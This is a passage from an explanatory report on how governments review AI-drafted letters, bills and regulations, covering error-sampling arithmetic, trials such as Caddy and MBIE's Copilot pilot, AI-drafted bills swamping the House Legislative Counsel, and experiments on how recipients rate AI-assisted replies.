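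But the saving is a forecast, and measured savings have been smaller. If an AI draft saves only eight minutes, adding a ten-minute review makes each letter take two minutes longer than before. Colorado's adjudicators saved four seconds per questionnaire. The Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) found small savings across most tasks, with the largest on written ones, and no evidence that they made the department more productive. Its analysts counted time spent on unused Copilot output as a loss, a sensible step that few others take.

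A larger British trial had better results. According to Computing's *Civil servants save two weeks a year with AI, report*, users saved 24 minutes a day on drafting documents, although 17% of respondents reported no saving. The daily figure can't be converted into minutes per letter without knowing how many letters people wrote.

Some offices don't have the data to calculate the saving. When a member of the House of Lords asked what a letter costs, the Treasury minister Lord Livermore replied that the department does not record staff time per case, though he expected AI to make casework faster and cheaper (Parallel Parliament, *Treasury*, 2025). Three French government inspectorates reviewed AI across the public service and reported that AI's own costs are hard to estimate and often higher than planned (Letier, Mercier and colleagues, *Le déploiement de l'intelligence artificielle dans les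 administrations publiques*, 2026).

### Why 300 clean letters prove less than they seem to

An office could try to find out how many errors survive review by picking 300 sent letters at random and checking each one thoroughly. Suppose it finds no errors. If a share *p* of all its letters is wrong, the probability of drawing 300 good ones is

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰.

With *p* at 1%, this comes to 0.049, so an office with a 1% error rate would get a clean sample about one month in twenty. A clean sample therefore only just rules out a 1% error rate by the usual 95% standard, and it can't rule out 0.9%. At that rate, an office sending 10,000 letters a month would give 90 people a wrong answer. As a rule of thumb, a clean sample of *n* letters is compatible with an error rate of up to about 3/*n*, so an office that wants to rule out 0.1% needs a clean sample of 3,000 letters.

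This assumes that whoever checks the sample never misses an error. If they catch only 60% of errors, the same clean sample is compatible with an error rate of about 1.7%. Sample checkers therefore need more time than ordinary reviewers, say half an hour a letter. That comes to 150 hours a month, less than a tenth of the time a second reviewer would need to check every letter. However, checking a sample after posting can't prevent wrong letters from going out.

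An office can't skip this work by relying on its model's score on a public test. In *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 1,300 papers on tests of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. None met all their criteria for use in government, which include realistic tasks and specific relevance to the public sector. Only 1.9% reported any measure of fairness. For letters, a simple measure would be whether the office makes more mistakes when a citizen writes in poor English. An overall error rate wouldn't show this difference, and a sample of 300 may contain too few such letters to detect it.

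### Which designs have evidence behind them

Some offices have the model choose from replies that staff wrote and approved in advance, so it can't invent a rule. Apolitical's *Consular Digital Triage* describes a British Foreign Office tool that does this for citizens abroad with questions about matters such as lost passports. The office gets about 100,000 of these enquiries a year. People who need more help can still send their question to an official. Because the replies are reused, staff can spend days checking a reply once instead of ten minutes each time it is sent.

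It can still choose the wrong passage. The Treasury uses a similar tool that sorts emails and may suggest standard lines, while staff write and sign the replies. The Independent reported that officials put its accuracy at around 70% and called this "as good or better than existing processes". At that rate, about three in ten of its results would be wrong. Approved passages also suit common questions much better than Ms Doyle's, because a standard text on savings wouldn't mention her mother.

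Linking a draft's sources should shorten the five-minute step, since the reviewer can open rule 12 with one click, but a link helps only if the reviewer reads the passage. The evidence is mixed on whether links make the step better. Colorado's adjudicators did well with the claim on screen, but doctors were much more likely to accept a wrong answer when a cited source seemed to support it.

A second model can do some of that reading. In *AI-Voyager* (2026), a system for public debate about AI rules, a model must check every claim in an answer against only the passages attached to it. Numbers, dates, conditions and exceptions must match, and the model can't treat an excerpt from a bill as proof that the whole bill lacks a safeguard. This check should catch the misquoted rule 12 and the wrong start date in Ms Doyle's letter if someone has attached the right passages, but it would pass an outdated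 rule that the draft quotes correctly. The model may also not be as strict as instructed, so an office would have to measure how many errors it catches, as it would for a person.

An office can estimate how many errors its reviewers catch by planting known errors in drafts. If it plants 100 in a month's drafts and reviewers find 60, their true catch rate is probably between 50% and 70%. Reviewing those drafts takes about 17 hours. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, by projecting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. The practice may also improve reviewers, since Sterz and colleagues cite research in which people who had seen a system's errors in training became better at spotting them. Someone must remove any missed test error before the letter goes out. The test errors must also resemble real ones and vary, because repeating the same one, such as an invented regulation, would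 mostly train reviewers to look for that error.

The GOV.UK Chat team reviewed a sample of more than 1,000 of the chatbot's question-and-answer pairs by hand during its pilots, according to Government Transformation's *GDS reports improved accuracy and user satisfaction in GOV.UK Chat pilots*. Even if reviewers found no errors in a sample of that size, the true error rate could still be as high as about 0.3%.

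The most promising way to save reviewers' time is to match the review to the stakes. Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 drafts deal with money or deadlines and get two independent full reviews, while the other 8,000 get a three-minute look that catches 30% of errors. Reviewing then takes 1,067 hours, compared with 1,667 when every draft gets one full review. With a 5% error rate in both groups, more errors go out in total (296 instead of 200), but fewer of them concern money or deadlines (16 instead of 40).

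Offices need to sort letters by how much harm a mistake could do. Templer and Jackson sort them by how hard they are to answer, which makes sense for deciding how to instruct the model but is a poor guide to the stakes. A letter that only tells Ms Doyle when she must appeal is very simple, but a mistake in it could cost her the payment. If software does the sorting, the office also needs to check a sample of the letters marked for quick review to find any that were sorted wrongly.

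### What evaluations of working tools have measured

Several governments have published results for tools in real use or on trial. Most of the figures are about speed and satisfaction.

France has one of the largest schemes. Since October 2023, staff have used AI to help answer comments about public services on the site Services Publics+. They were supposed to check and edit each reply before sending it. After two months, the Ministère de la Transformation et de la Fonction publiques announced in *Intelligence artificielle* (2023) that about 1,000 volunteers were using the tool, that average reply times had fallen from seven days to three, and that 74% of users were satisfied with the answer. Letier and colleagues report a fall from 19 days to three and say that satisfaction rose. The starting points differ, perhaps because the figures cover different services or periods, but the improvement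 is large either way. However, the ministry gave no error rate, and a mistake in a reply to an online comment rarely causes anyone to lose a payment, so the result is weak evidence for using the same process on benefit letters.

The British tool Caddy comes closer to substantive review. The government's AI incubator developed it with Citizens Advice, a charity whose advisers help people with problems such as debt and housing. When an adviser asks a question, Caddy drafts an answer from approved sources, and a supervisor must check it before the adviser sees it. Clients always speak to a human, according to Stanford Justice Innovation. The project's page, *Caddy*, reports early results from a randomised trial in which supervisors approved 80% of answers unchanged, an answer took about four minutes including the check, and advisers with the tool were 1.5 times as likely to resolve the client's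 problem.

That last figure is the most encouraging one in any of these evaluations, because it concerns what happened to the client. The 80% is harder to interpret. Supervisors held back or revised one answer in five, so they weren't approving everything unchanged. But if those 20 in every 100 were only 60% of the faulty answers, another 13 faulty ones would have reached the advisers. The adviser is a further check that a letter lacks, since someone talking to Ms Doyle would soon notice that the answer didn't cover her mother's money.

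In MBIE's trial, seven people used Copilot to draft ministerial replies. Experts and managers scored each reply out of 30, with up to five points for each of six qualities, including accuracy. Four of the drafters had earlier letters, policy documents and references to the law, and the other three had none of these. On simple letters, the group with source material averaged 28 and the group without it averaged 18. On complex letters, the averages were 24 and 23.

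With so few people, the second comparison means very little, but the gap on simple letters is big enough to take seriously. It suggests that an office should fix its reference library before refining its instructions to the model. MBIE's library still needs work, as staff said they could not search past letters by subject or find the final versions that ministers had signed. Templer and Jackson also report that drafting became four to ten times faster, though only "anecdotally". Adding up the scores is a weakness, because a reply with a perfect style and a false deadline could lose all five points for accuracy and still get 25 out of 30, more than several of the letters in the trial.

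The Department for Business and Trade found that people checked Copilot's output inconsistently, and users reported hallucinations in it. The department gave out 1,000 licences, about 70% of them to volunteers, and 32% of participants returned the diary that most of the findings are based on. People who keep a diary for an evaluation are probably more careful than average, so checking in the rest of the department may well be even less consistent.

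### When to write without AI

In the simplest case, a letter takes longer to check than to write. An official who knows Ms Doyle's deadline can type "You have until 2 April" faster than they can instruct a model and review its four-paragraph draft.

Officials should also write the letter themselves when there is nothing to check a draft against, such as when the policy is new or the facts came up in a phone call that nobody wrote down. Templer and Jackson found that difficult letters still needed a human to steer them. When officials discover that their reasons for a decision are unsound, it is often because they had to explain them in a letter. Ms Doyle's reviewer found the doubtful refusal, but only by redoing most of the work. The template policy for congressional offices similarly bars staff from using AI to replace human judgement on how to resolve a constituent's case.

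Apologies and letters to bereaved families also belong on the list, even when a model could write them flawlessly. In research for the Department for Transport's *Using AI in consultations and correspondence*, people broadly accepted AI drafting if the quality was good, but some remained highly sceptical about letters, which they thought needed more empathy.

Offices also have a reason to write some ordinary letters without AI. Staff at MBIE worried that AI drafting would take away one of the main ways analysts learn a subject. If an office stops writing letters itself, in a few years it will have reviewers who never learned the rules by applying them. The office could pick one letter in twenty at random and have someone answer it from scratch. With 10,000 letters a month and 29 extra minutes for each one answered this way, that would take about 242 extra hours a month. The office could also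 compare these 500 letters with the AI-assisted ones to find out which kind contains more errors.

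## What does review of AI-drafted bills and regulations require?

A bill is harder to check than Ms Doyle's letter. A reviewer can check the letter against the rules on savings, which stay the same whatever it claims, but a bill changes the rules. If a legislature enacts a clause with the wrong word in it, that word becomes law, and officials have to apply it until someone amends it or a court finds a reason not to. The reviewer therefore has to compare the text with all the existing law it affects and with what the sponsor wants to happen, which the sponsor may not have worked out yet.

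In the US House of Representatives, the nonpartisan lawyers of the Office of the Legislative Counsel review AI-drafted bills. This office and its Senate counterpart draft the text of most federal legislation, according to Cross and Gluck (2023). For *AI slop is swamping a House office that drafts US laws* (August 2026), Politico interviewed eight current and former officials who had worked with the House office. They described a flood of AI-generated proposals, many full of errors, from members' staff and outside groups.

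### Deciding the policy before writing the text

The Next Web's *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws* reports that Wade Ballou, who led the office from 2016 to 2024, told Politico that AI struggles to choose between a tax credit, a deduction, an exclusion and a grant when a bill hands out money. The choice makes a large difference. Suppose a member of Congress wants to give families $1,000 towards insulating their homes. One family has $4,000 of taxable income, taxed at 10%, so it owes $400. Another is rich and pays 37% on the top slice of its income.

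| Form of help | Poorer family gains | Richer family gains |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction: $1,000 less income to tax | $100 | $370 |
| Exclusion: no tax on $1,000 that someone else gives them | $100 | $370 |
| Credit: $1,000 off the tax bill | $400 | $1,000 |
| Refundable credit: the same, but any excess is paid out | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Tax-free grant | $1,000 | $1,000 |

A grant also needs an agency to run it and money that Congress has set aside. A model asked for a bill that "gives families $1,000 for insulation" may pick one of the five and write it up in convincing legal language. A sponsor who didn't know there was a choice won't learn of it from the draft.

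An experienced drafter asks questions before writing. TaxProf Blog's *AI Slop Floods Legislative Counsel After Decades of Declining Congressional Capacity* gives the example of Ward Hussey, the main drafter of US tax law for much of the postwar period. Members of the tax committee first met and agreed on the policy in ordinary language. Hussey and a colleague wrote the statute only after he had grilled the members' staff about the choices they had made, the consequences and the alternatives.

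AI makes it easy to do this in the opposite order, with the text first and the policy later or never. The trend began before AI. In the mid-1990s, the same committee started to demand legislative language before its meetings. But with AI, nobody has to struggle with the text. Staff who use it to draft proposals no longer have to "learn the issue as deeply", according to Engadget's *AI-generated bills are reportedly causing problems in the Capitol*. They may then be unable to tell a lawyer whether the credit is refundable.

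### Definitions and references

A bill's definition of a word applies everywhere the bill uses that word. One person who works with the House office told Politico about bills that define a state as only the 50 states, which can exclude Washington DC and tribal nations from a federal programme. A reviewer who reads "each State shall receive" later in the insulation bill will see nothing wrong unless they go back to the definition and check who it leaves out.

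Reviewers also have to know where the text will end up, because existing definitions can change its meaning. The US tax code, for example, defines "State" to include Washington DC where that is necessary to carry out the code. A clause about states added to the code would probably cover DC without mentioning it, but the same clause in a free-standing bill might not.

Human drafters get this wrong too. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 offered tax credits for health insurance bought on an exchange "established by the State". In *King v. Burwell* (2015), the Supreme Court had to decide whether that phrase included exchanges the federal government had set up in states that didn't build their own. The Court ruled six to three that it did. Millions of people could have lost their credits if the Court had read the phrase differently.

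Wrong references to existing statutes are the third problem. Many bills consist largely of instructions to change other laws, such as "strike paragraph (2) of section 30 and insert the following". If the model cites the wrong paragraph, the bill may delete a rule that nobody meant to change. This is harder to catch than the invented articles in the HHS notices, because a quick look-up will usually find the paragraph. The reviewer has to open the current version of the law, carry out the instruction and read the result. Ari Hershowitz, a lawyer and technologist who has worked with the office, called incorrect references "a guaranteed way of introducing thousands of bugs into our legal system".

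### What the workload figures show

Much of the coverage paired these complaints with a 72% rise in requests to the office. The figure comes from Burke (2025), *Statement of Warren Burke, Legislative Counsel*, the office head's budget testimony to Congress. It compares the first 60 days of the Congress that began in January 2025 with the first 60 days of the previous one. In March 2026, Burke gave totals for the first 13 months of each Congress, and The Next Web points out that these had risen by only 5.7%.

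Both figures can be right. Subtracting the first 60 days from the 13-month totals shows what happened in between.

| Period | Requests, Congress of 2023–24 | Requests, Congress of 2025–26 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 60 days | 3,271 | 5,623 | +72% |
| Rest of the first 13 months | 18,708 | 17,616 | −6% |
| All 13 months | 21,979 | 23,239 | +5.7% |

If the office counted requests the same way both times, it received slightly fewer after the early rush than it had in the previous Congress. Unfinished bills expire when a Congress ends, so members always begin each new Congress by requesting many drafts. They may just have asked sooner in 2025, when one party had won both chambers and the presidency, than in 2023, when the House needed four days to elect a speaker.

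Neither figure isolates the effect of AI. Burke's 2025 statement mentions AI only as something the office was trying to understand, not as a cause of the increase. Demand was also growing well before ChatGPT appeared near the end of the 2021–22 Congress. Members introduced 9,709 House bills in that Congress, up from 6,536 in the Congress of 2015–16. BPC Action's *BPCA FY27 Leg Branch House Appropriations Requests* points to another cause, the Supreme Court's 2024 *Loper Bright* decision. Judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, so Congress has to spell out more itself.

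The main complaint is that AI-drafted text takes longer to deal with, which a count of requests doesn't measure. The 13-month total works out at roughly one request per working day for each of the office's 78 lawyers. If AI drafts added an hour to one request in ten, the extra work would occupy about one full-time lawyer without changing the number of requests.

The limited evidence suggests that AI drafts add to the office's work. An anonymous person who has advised the office on technology told Politico that it spends more time fixing AI-drafted legislation than it would need to write the same bill from scratch. That is one person's impression, and nobody has published timings. But Burke wrote in the March testimony that text from outside, "human or computer", often takes significantly longer to review and revise, and that the office was "bracing for AI to expand our workload" in the near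 term. Bills drafted by lobbyists were already a problem before AI, but lobbyists can now produce them much faster.

Here too, AI saves time for one person and adds work for another. A member's aide gets a bill in minutes, and a lawyer elsewhere spends the day repairing it. Pitsuriak writes in *In the US, congressmen are massively using artificial intelligence to generate bills* that the repairs can delay legislation, and that mistaken references left in the bill could lead to lawsuits.

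Hiring more lawyers helps only slowly. Burke describes a "training bottleneck", in which the experts who draft in a field must also train its newcomers. The office grew from 47 lawyers in 2018 to 73 in April 2025, but their average experience fell from 15.5 years to 12.1. It takes drafters years to learn to notice problems such as a definition of "State" that will cause trouble in another statute.

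The office has also created a "formatting only" track for people who bring their own text and don't want legal review. This is a sensible way to prioritize lawyers' time, since they prepared nearly three times as many bills as members introduced in the Congress of 2023–24, and most introduced bills never become law. But an AI draft can then look like a professionally drafted bill when no lawyer has considered what it would do. Anyone who later reuses that text, perhaps by attaching it to a bill that will pass, needs to know which track it came through.

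### The Luna summary

In June 2026 the office of Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, filed an amendment to the annual defence bill. The first line of its summary contained a time stamp and the words that introduce an answer from the chatbot Claude. The Washington Post reported that an aide had pasted in the chatbot's output without removing this text. Luna replied that most staff use AI.

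She said that her office had used AI only for the summary. Gizmodo's *‘It’s Absolutely Terrifying’* reports that in an earlier post, which she deleted and replaced, she had seemed to confirm that AI had also edited the legislation. So it isn't clear whether her office used AI on the amendment's text. House rules would have allowed this as long as AI didn't finalise the legislation.

The stray words did no legal harm, but they show that nobody had read even the first line properly. Summaries need more careful review than that. Members filed more than 1,387 amendments to the defence bill for 2025 with the committee that decides which ones reach the floor, and few can have read them all in full. A fluent summary that misdescribed an amendment would have attracted much less attention than Luna's and could have misled members about what they were voting on.

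### A tool that stops when it is unsure

The House already has software for one part of the check. The Comparative Print Suite uses language processing to interpret a bill's amending instructions and shows how existing law would read with the changes made. When it can't place a change with confidence, it returns an error. Hershowitz told Politico that "there's no hallucinations."

It can be this strict because its task has a right answer. The words that the bill would strike are either in paragraph (2) or not. A chatbot asked to write a bill on home insulation has no comparable test for its output, so it produces a complete draft whether or not the request made sense.

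The Suite would help a reviewer most with wrong references. Some would trigger an error, and others would become obvious when the reviewer saw the wrong sentence crossed out. It is much less useful for the other two problems. If a bill defines a state as the 50 states, the Suite will display that definition without an error, and it can't show that the sponsor wanted a refundable credit. A clean comparison shows only that the instructions can be carried out, and reviewers shouldn't treat it as evidence that the bill is sound.

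Charlotte Lee, who helped design the Suite, told Politico that members and interest groups may write with AI, but the office's lawyers can't use commercial AI tools. That restriction may be changing, because Burke testified in March that a staff group is evaluating Microsoft Copilot for work such as legal research.

### Regulations also need reasons

Agencies write regulations under powers granted by a legislature. Regulations bind people much as statutes do, but no elected chamber has to vote on the text. In the United States, an agency normally publishes a proposal, takes public comments, answers the significant ones and explains its decision in a preamble. A reviewer therefore has to check the rule, the reasons for it and the answers to the comments.

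ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini. It based its report on department records and interviews with six staff members. Gregory Zerzan, the department's general counsel, told colleagues that getting a draft rule from Gemini shouldn't take more than 20 minutes, and wanted rules to go from idea to White House review in 30 days. "We want good enough," he said, according to meeting notes. The department had already used AI to draft one aviation rule, which was still unpublished.

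At a demonstration in December 2025, the presenter told more than 100 staff that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work. He had it draft a sample proposal, but one attendee recalled that the text of the regulation seemed to be missing. The presenter wasn't worried about fabrications because he expected staff to catch them. One employee took this to mean that their job would be to "proofread this machine product". The department had lost more than 100 lawyers since President Trump returned to office.

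Staff also remembered the presenter calling most of the content of preambles "word salad". This is a serious legal mistake, because judges assess a rule on the reasons the agency published, as HHS learned in the Hennepin case. Those reasons must also be the real ones. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court rejected the government's explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census because it appeared contrived. A model can write a plausible justification for almost any rule, even a justification that nobody at the agency had in mind when choosing the rule.

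People outside the department share its staff's worry. SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026) reports that former federal officials have warned that courts may overturn actions associated with AI. *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (Newhouse, 2026) reports concern that AI could make agencies' decisions harder to explain and defend.

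The most useful guide to reviewing AI-drafted bills and regulations is *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (Ascher, 2026). Ascher, a lawyer at the policy group Governing for Impact, would treat a model like a diligent junior employee and bar agencies from using it where checking the output takes as much effort as doing the work. An agency could then ask a model whether a rule is consistent with one court case, but not whether it is consistent with every relevant case.

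A model can quickly summarise the thousands of public comments that a proposed rule may attract, but a court can strike the rule down if the agency ignored a significant one. If the model's summary omits one important comment, a reviewer who reads a random tenth of the comments has only a one in ten chance of reading it. Ascher suggests testing the model on past rules whose comments staff have already analysed by hand, or against comments that the agency has itself identified as significant.

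Two of Ascher's other proposals would be easy to adopt. An agency should generate only as much text as its staff can properly review, which is roughly the opposite of Zerzan's plan for "flooding the zone". Reviewers should also see the prompts as well as the draft. An official who reads a preamble listing six reasons to repeal a safety rule will judge it differently after learning that the prompt was "give six reasons to repeal this rule".

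### Can AI draft a law worth enacting?

Daniel Schuman of the American Governance Institute told Politico that AI is "not capable of drafting legislation that you would want to enact into law". The Next Web notes that no bill voted on by either chamber of Congress has turned out to be written entirely by AI, though some may have gone unnoticed because staff are reluctant to admit using it. Decker's *Who Uses AI in Congress?* makes a first attempt to measure use with detection software, but the software can't establish who decided what a clause should do.

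Legislative bodies elsewhere have already passed text drafted by AI. California's legislature adopted an AI-drafted resolution on AI policy in 2023, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal, though the resolution isn't a law. Later that year, the city council of Porto Alegre in Brazil unanimously passed an ordinance on stolen water meters, and the councillor who had proposed it then revealed that ChatGPT had written it. However, a short local ordinance on one subject is much easier to draft than an amendment to the US tax code. Passing the council was also a low standard, since the vote shows only that the text was acceptable to people who didn't know AI had written it.

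The complaints from the House office are good evidence of what happens when someone without drafting experience asks a general chatbot for a bill and forwards the result, but weaker evidence of what the models can do. Lawyers recognise an AI draft most easily when it is bad, and may mistake a good one for the work of a careful aide. When a draft uses a deduction although the sponsor wanted a grant, the person who requested it is partly at fault for not specifying which.

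TaxProf Blog argues instead for using AI as one tool in a conversation between policymakers and expert drafters. In the insulation example, the lawyer could have a model list the choices the sponsor hasn't made yet, then test the draft on invented households, such as a family in Washington DC or one that owes no tax. More model errors are acceptable in this role, because the lawyer can dismiss a silly objection in a minute, whereas a wrong clause that nobody notices may deprive a whole group of its benefits. Ballou is more cautious, accepting that AI can help lawmakers process information but doubting that it can replace the art of drafting.

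Nobody seems to have published the test that would decide between them, in which experienced counsel draft the same bills with and without a current model and other counsel grade the results blind. FedScoop reported in June 2026 that the Congressional Research Service, which writes the official summaries of bills, has looked at using AI for its backlog of summaries and insists on a "highly skilled human in the loop". A summary is easier to check than a draft bill because the reviewer can compare it with the bill it summarises. Some House Republicans have a specialised drafting tool, the "Byrd Bot", described in Bloomberg Government's *House Conservatives Use ‘Byrd Bot’ AI Tool to Craft Budget Plan* (2026). It generates text meant to comply with the Senate's Byrd Rule, which keeps non-budget measures out of certain budget bills. The Senate's parliamentarian advises on what the rule allows,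 and that advice could eventually show how often the tool's text complies.

Working this way takes an expert, and many of the legislators who rely on AI don't have one. The Economist (2026) reports that 44% of US state legislative staff used AI at work in 2025, up from 20% a year earlier, and that most state legislators turn to it because they have too little help. South Dakota lawmakers have no full-time staff, and Amber Hulse, a state senator there, told The Washington Post that she uses AI for almost everything, including writing legislation.

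One California lawmaker wants to amend the state constitution to bar the use of AI to draft legislation, according to WCBE's *A California lawmaker wants to stop AI from being used to write* (2026). A ban would be hard to enforce, because a clause copied from a chatbot looks like any other once someone has retyped it. It could also stop careful drafters from using AI openly while others continued in private. A reviewer who doesn't know that AI wrote a bill has less reason to ask whether anyone chose the deduction.

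## How do recipients judge AI-assisted replies?

Offices that adopt AI drafting often hope that recipients will like the replies better than the standard texts used before. In the experiments so far, readers have usually rated AI-assisted replies more highly. The size of the improvement depends mostly on which reply the researchers chose for comparison, and the readers had no way to tell whether a reply was true.

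### Kreps and Jakesch's two experiments

The best-known study is *Can AI communication tools increase legislative responsiveness and trust in democratic institutions?*, which Sarah Kreps and Maurice Jakesch of Cornell University published in *Government Information Quarterly* in 2023. Both also worked on Dispatch, the mock mail program in which 120 people played a legislator's staff. The GovLab's *Conversing with Congress* (2023) describes their two experiments.

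In the first experiment, each participant received four replies to a constituent's query. One came from a person writing with AI support, one from AI under strong human oversight, and one from AI alone. The fourth was either an ordinary human reply or boilerplate. Participants responded to the statement "the legislator can be trusted". Only some groups were told which replies AI had drafted.

All the AI replies gained the legislator more trust than boilerplate did, particularly those with human involvement. The GovLab reports the direction of these results but not their size. Its headline finding, that generative AI "increases constituent trust", is too broad, because it holds for constituents who would otherwise have received a form letter but may not hold for those who would have received a careful personal answer. Kreps and Jakesch themselves warned against overstating the results. The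 GovLab also had a reason to be enthusiastic, since its students were building such a tool for a member of Congress at the time.

In the second experiment, Kreps and Jakesch compared relevant, responsive AI replies with poor, irrelevant ones, because models were then more prone to errors. Fu and colleagues cite a 2022 chapter by Kreps as showing that a model that performs badly, for instance by repeating itself, may weaken constituents' trust in their representatives. The chapter has almost the same title as Kreps and Jakesch's article, so it probably draws on the same research and shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

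It makes sense that irrelevant replies would reduce trust, because people can tell when a reply ignores their question, as Mr Hale could. Boilerplate ignores it too, but people recognise a form letter and know that everyone gets the same one. A reply that uses Mr Hale's name and thanks him for raising the matter implies that somebody read his letter, so it may well annoy him more if it misses the point. The idea that he would be more annoyed is a guess about motives, which the experiment didn't set out to measure.

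The result also limits what an office can conclude from the first experiment, because AI replies don't earn trust just by being fluent and personal. Current models stay on the subject much better than GPT-3 did, but a drafting tool that retrieves the wrong briefing passage can still produce a polished reply that doesn't address what the person asked. In a talk abstract published by Stanford HAI, Kreps concludes from experiments of this kind that disclosure and human accountability are important.

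### A thousand readers of the Dispatch letters

In the second half of the Dispatch study, Fu and colleagues recruited 1,000 people on Prolific and showed them mock email exchanges, each with a citizen's letter and a reply. Each person rated four replies by how far they agreed that "The reply is helpful and reasonable". The researchers converted the five possible answers to a scale from 0 to 1, so one step, such as from neutral to mild agreement, is worth 0.25.

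| Reply | Who or what wrote it | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Edited full draft | GPT-3, then a participant who could change it | 0.69 |
| Unedited draft | GPT-3 alone | 0.62 |
| Reply with sentence suggestions | A participant, with single sentences from GPT-3 | 0.60 |
| Human reply | A participant without AI | 0.57 |
| Boilerplate reply | Real legislators' offices, as a standard text | 0.24 |

These scores are for replies without an AI label. The edited drafts scored 0.12 higher than the unaided human replies, or about half a step, and this difference is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.0001). The unedited drafts scored 0.05 higher than the human replies, but that difference is less certain (p = 0.054).

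Half of the raters saw a label on the AI replies that read, "Elements of this reply were generated by an AI communication tool." With the label, ratings fell from 0.69 to 0.65 for edited drafts and from 0.62 to 0.56 for unedited ones. The first fall could be chance (p = 0.08). For the second, the paper reports p = 0.07, but its t-value of 2.67 implies a p-value of about 0.008 with this many raters. The t-value is almost certainly correct, because both the fall and the t-value are about one and a half times as large as for edited drafts (t = 1.75), as expected with similar numbers of ratings. The printed p-value is probably missing a zero, in which case the label did lower the rating of unedited drafts.

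These results don't show that human editing protects a letter from the effect of the label. The edited drafts lost 0.04 and the unedited ones 0.06, a difference well within the noise. The label also didn't mention that anyone had edited the reply, so readers had no reason to give credit for it. If anything, the phrase "elements of this reply" understated the AI's role in the unedited drafts, which GPT-3 had written entirely.

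Even with the label, edited drafts scored higher than the unaided human replies, and unedited drafts scored about the same as the human replies. Raters who knew AI was involved rated the letters slightly lower but still greatly preferred them to boilerplate.

These results probably come from the same participants as Kreps and Jakesch's first experiment. Both designs gave each participant three AI replies and one that was either human-written or boilerplate, both varied disclosure in the same way, and Kreps and Jakesch are two of the four Dispatch researchers. Most likely, a single survey asked about both helpfulness and trust, and each paper reported one of the answers. Neither Fu and colleagues nor The GovLab confirms this. Until someone clarifies this, it is safer to count the two results as one piece of evidence that people prefer AI-assisted replies to boilerplate, because they may be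 the same raters' answers to two questions.

### Better than what?

The choice of comparison reply affects the result more than anything the model does. In the Dispatch study, the best reply beat boilerplate by 0.45, while unaided human replies beat boilerplate by 0.33. An office could therefore get almost three quarters of the improvement without AI by having someone answer the letter.

A British experiment that did not involve AI supports this reading. In Soo, Weinberg and Dommett's *One moment, please* (2020), 1,500 members of the UK public read descriptions of contacting their MP about problems such as homelessness or NHS waiting times. The researchers varied how personal the MP's response was and how long it took. Personalised responses made people more satisfied and more likely to write again, and personalisation mattered more than speed.

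Campaign Lab's *The Power of Political Contact* (2025) reports effect sizes for what appears to be the same experiment. Personalised or engaged replies raised satisfaction by four to five points on an 11-point scale, however long the MP took to reply. Automated replies raised it by at most one point, and few of those effects were statistically significant. Four to five points is 40% to 50% of the scale, similar to the 0.45 lead of AI-assisted replies over boilerplate. The two studies used different questions in different countries, so the match is partly coincidence. Still, it suggests that people value AI-assisted replies mostly because they respond to what they wrote, which human replies can do just as well.

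The finding on speed also weakens one argument for AI drafting. If a personal reply is worth four points whether it comes quickly or slowly, sending it sooner does little to increase recipients' satisfaction. However, people imagining a wait for a questionnaire are probably more patient than people with a real problem, and someone who gets a late answer about an appeal deadline can miss the chance to appeal.

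Boilerplate is a fair comparison for an office that sends it. Many congressional offices do, and Neblo told Congress that automated responses, along with newsletters and social media blasts, "are not satisfying constituents". For an office that writes individual letters, the relevant comparison is a good letter of its own, which the Dispatch study doesn't include. Its human replies came from the members of the public who played staff, not trained aides. An automatic checker found more grammatical errors per word in their replies than in the edited drafts. An experienced aide who knows how the member voted should do better than 0.57.

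It is unknown how much better a careful letter from an experienced aide would score, but suppose it would score 0.75. One office receives 1,000 letters a month, answers 200 of them carefully and sends boilerplate to the other 800, for an average score of 0.34. If it switches to edited AI drafts for every letter, its average doubles to 0.69, although the 200 people who used to get careful letters are slightly worse off. A second office could cite the same experiment as the first to justify the switch, but if it already answers every letter carefully, its average would fall from 0.75 to 0.69.

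The first office would do even better if it kept the careful letters and used AI drafts only to replace boilerplate. Few evaluations of drafting tools report what citizens would otherwise have received, so an outsider usually can't tell which of these offices an evaluation describes.

### Real official replies, rewritten by GPT-4o

A newer experiment by Zhang and Nie (2026), reported in *Enhancing Communication Quality between Government and Citizens*, used 20 real exchanges from China's Local Leaders Message Board, a national website where people write to local officials and receive formal written answers. The exchanges covered requests, policy questions, complaints, suggestions and emergencies. GPT-4o rewrote the officials' replies to make them clearer, politer and more empathetic.

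The researchers recruited 220 citizens, who each rated three original replies and three rewrites on five-point scales, giving 1,320 ratings. Nobody told the raters that AI was involved. The table shows the gains after adjusting for differences between raters. The last column divides each gain by four, the distance from the bottom to the top of the scale, to allow comparison with the Dispatch scores.

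| What citizens rated | Gain on the five-point scale | Gain on a scale from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Politeness | 0.339 | 0.08 |
| Satisfaction with the content | 0.280 | 0.07 |
| Trust in government | 0.271 | 0.07 |
| Emotional satisfaction | 0.271 | 0.07 |
| Feeling heard | 0.244 | 0.06 |
| Clarity | 0.105 | 0.03 |

These gains are modest, far below the 0.45 gap between edited drafts and boilerplate in the Dispatch study. The questions, countries and models differ, but one would expect smaller gains when the comparison is a real answer to the citizen's question. The original replies already averaged about 3.5 or more out of five on most measures, which left less room for improvement.

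Politeness rose the most and clarity the least, and the gain in clarity only just reaches statistical significance. So the rewriting mainly made the replies more respectful, and did much less to help people understand them. That isn't trivial, because according to procedural justice theory, respectful treatment should make people more willing to accept an answer. But it differs from the plain explanations that offices often expect from these tools.

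To measure "trust in government," Zhang and Nie asked how far each response contributed to the person's trust in government, which they distinguish from overall trust in government. A person could say that a letter helped a little and still distrust the government as much as before.

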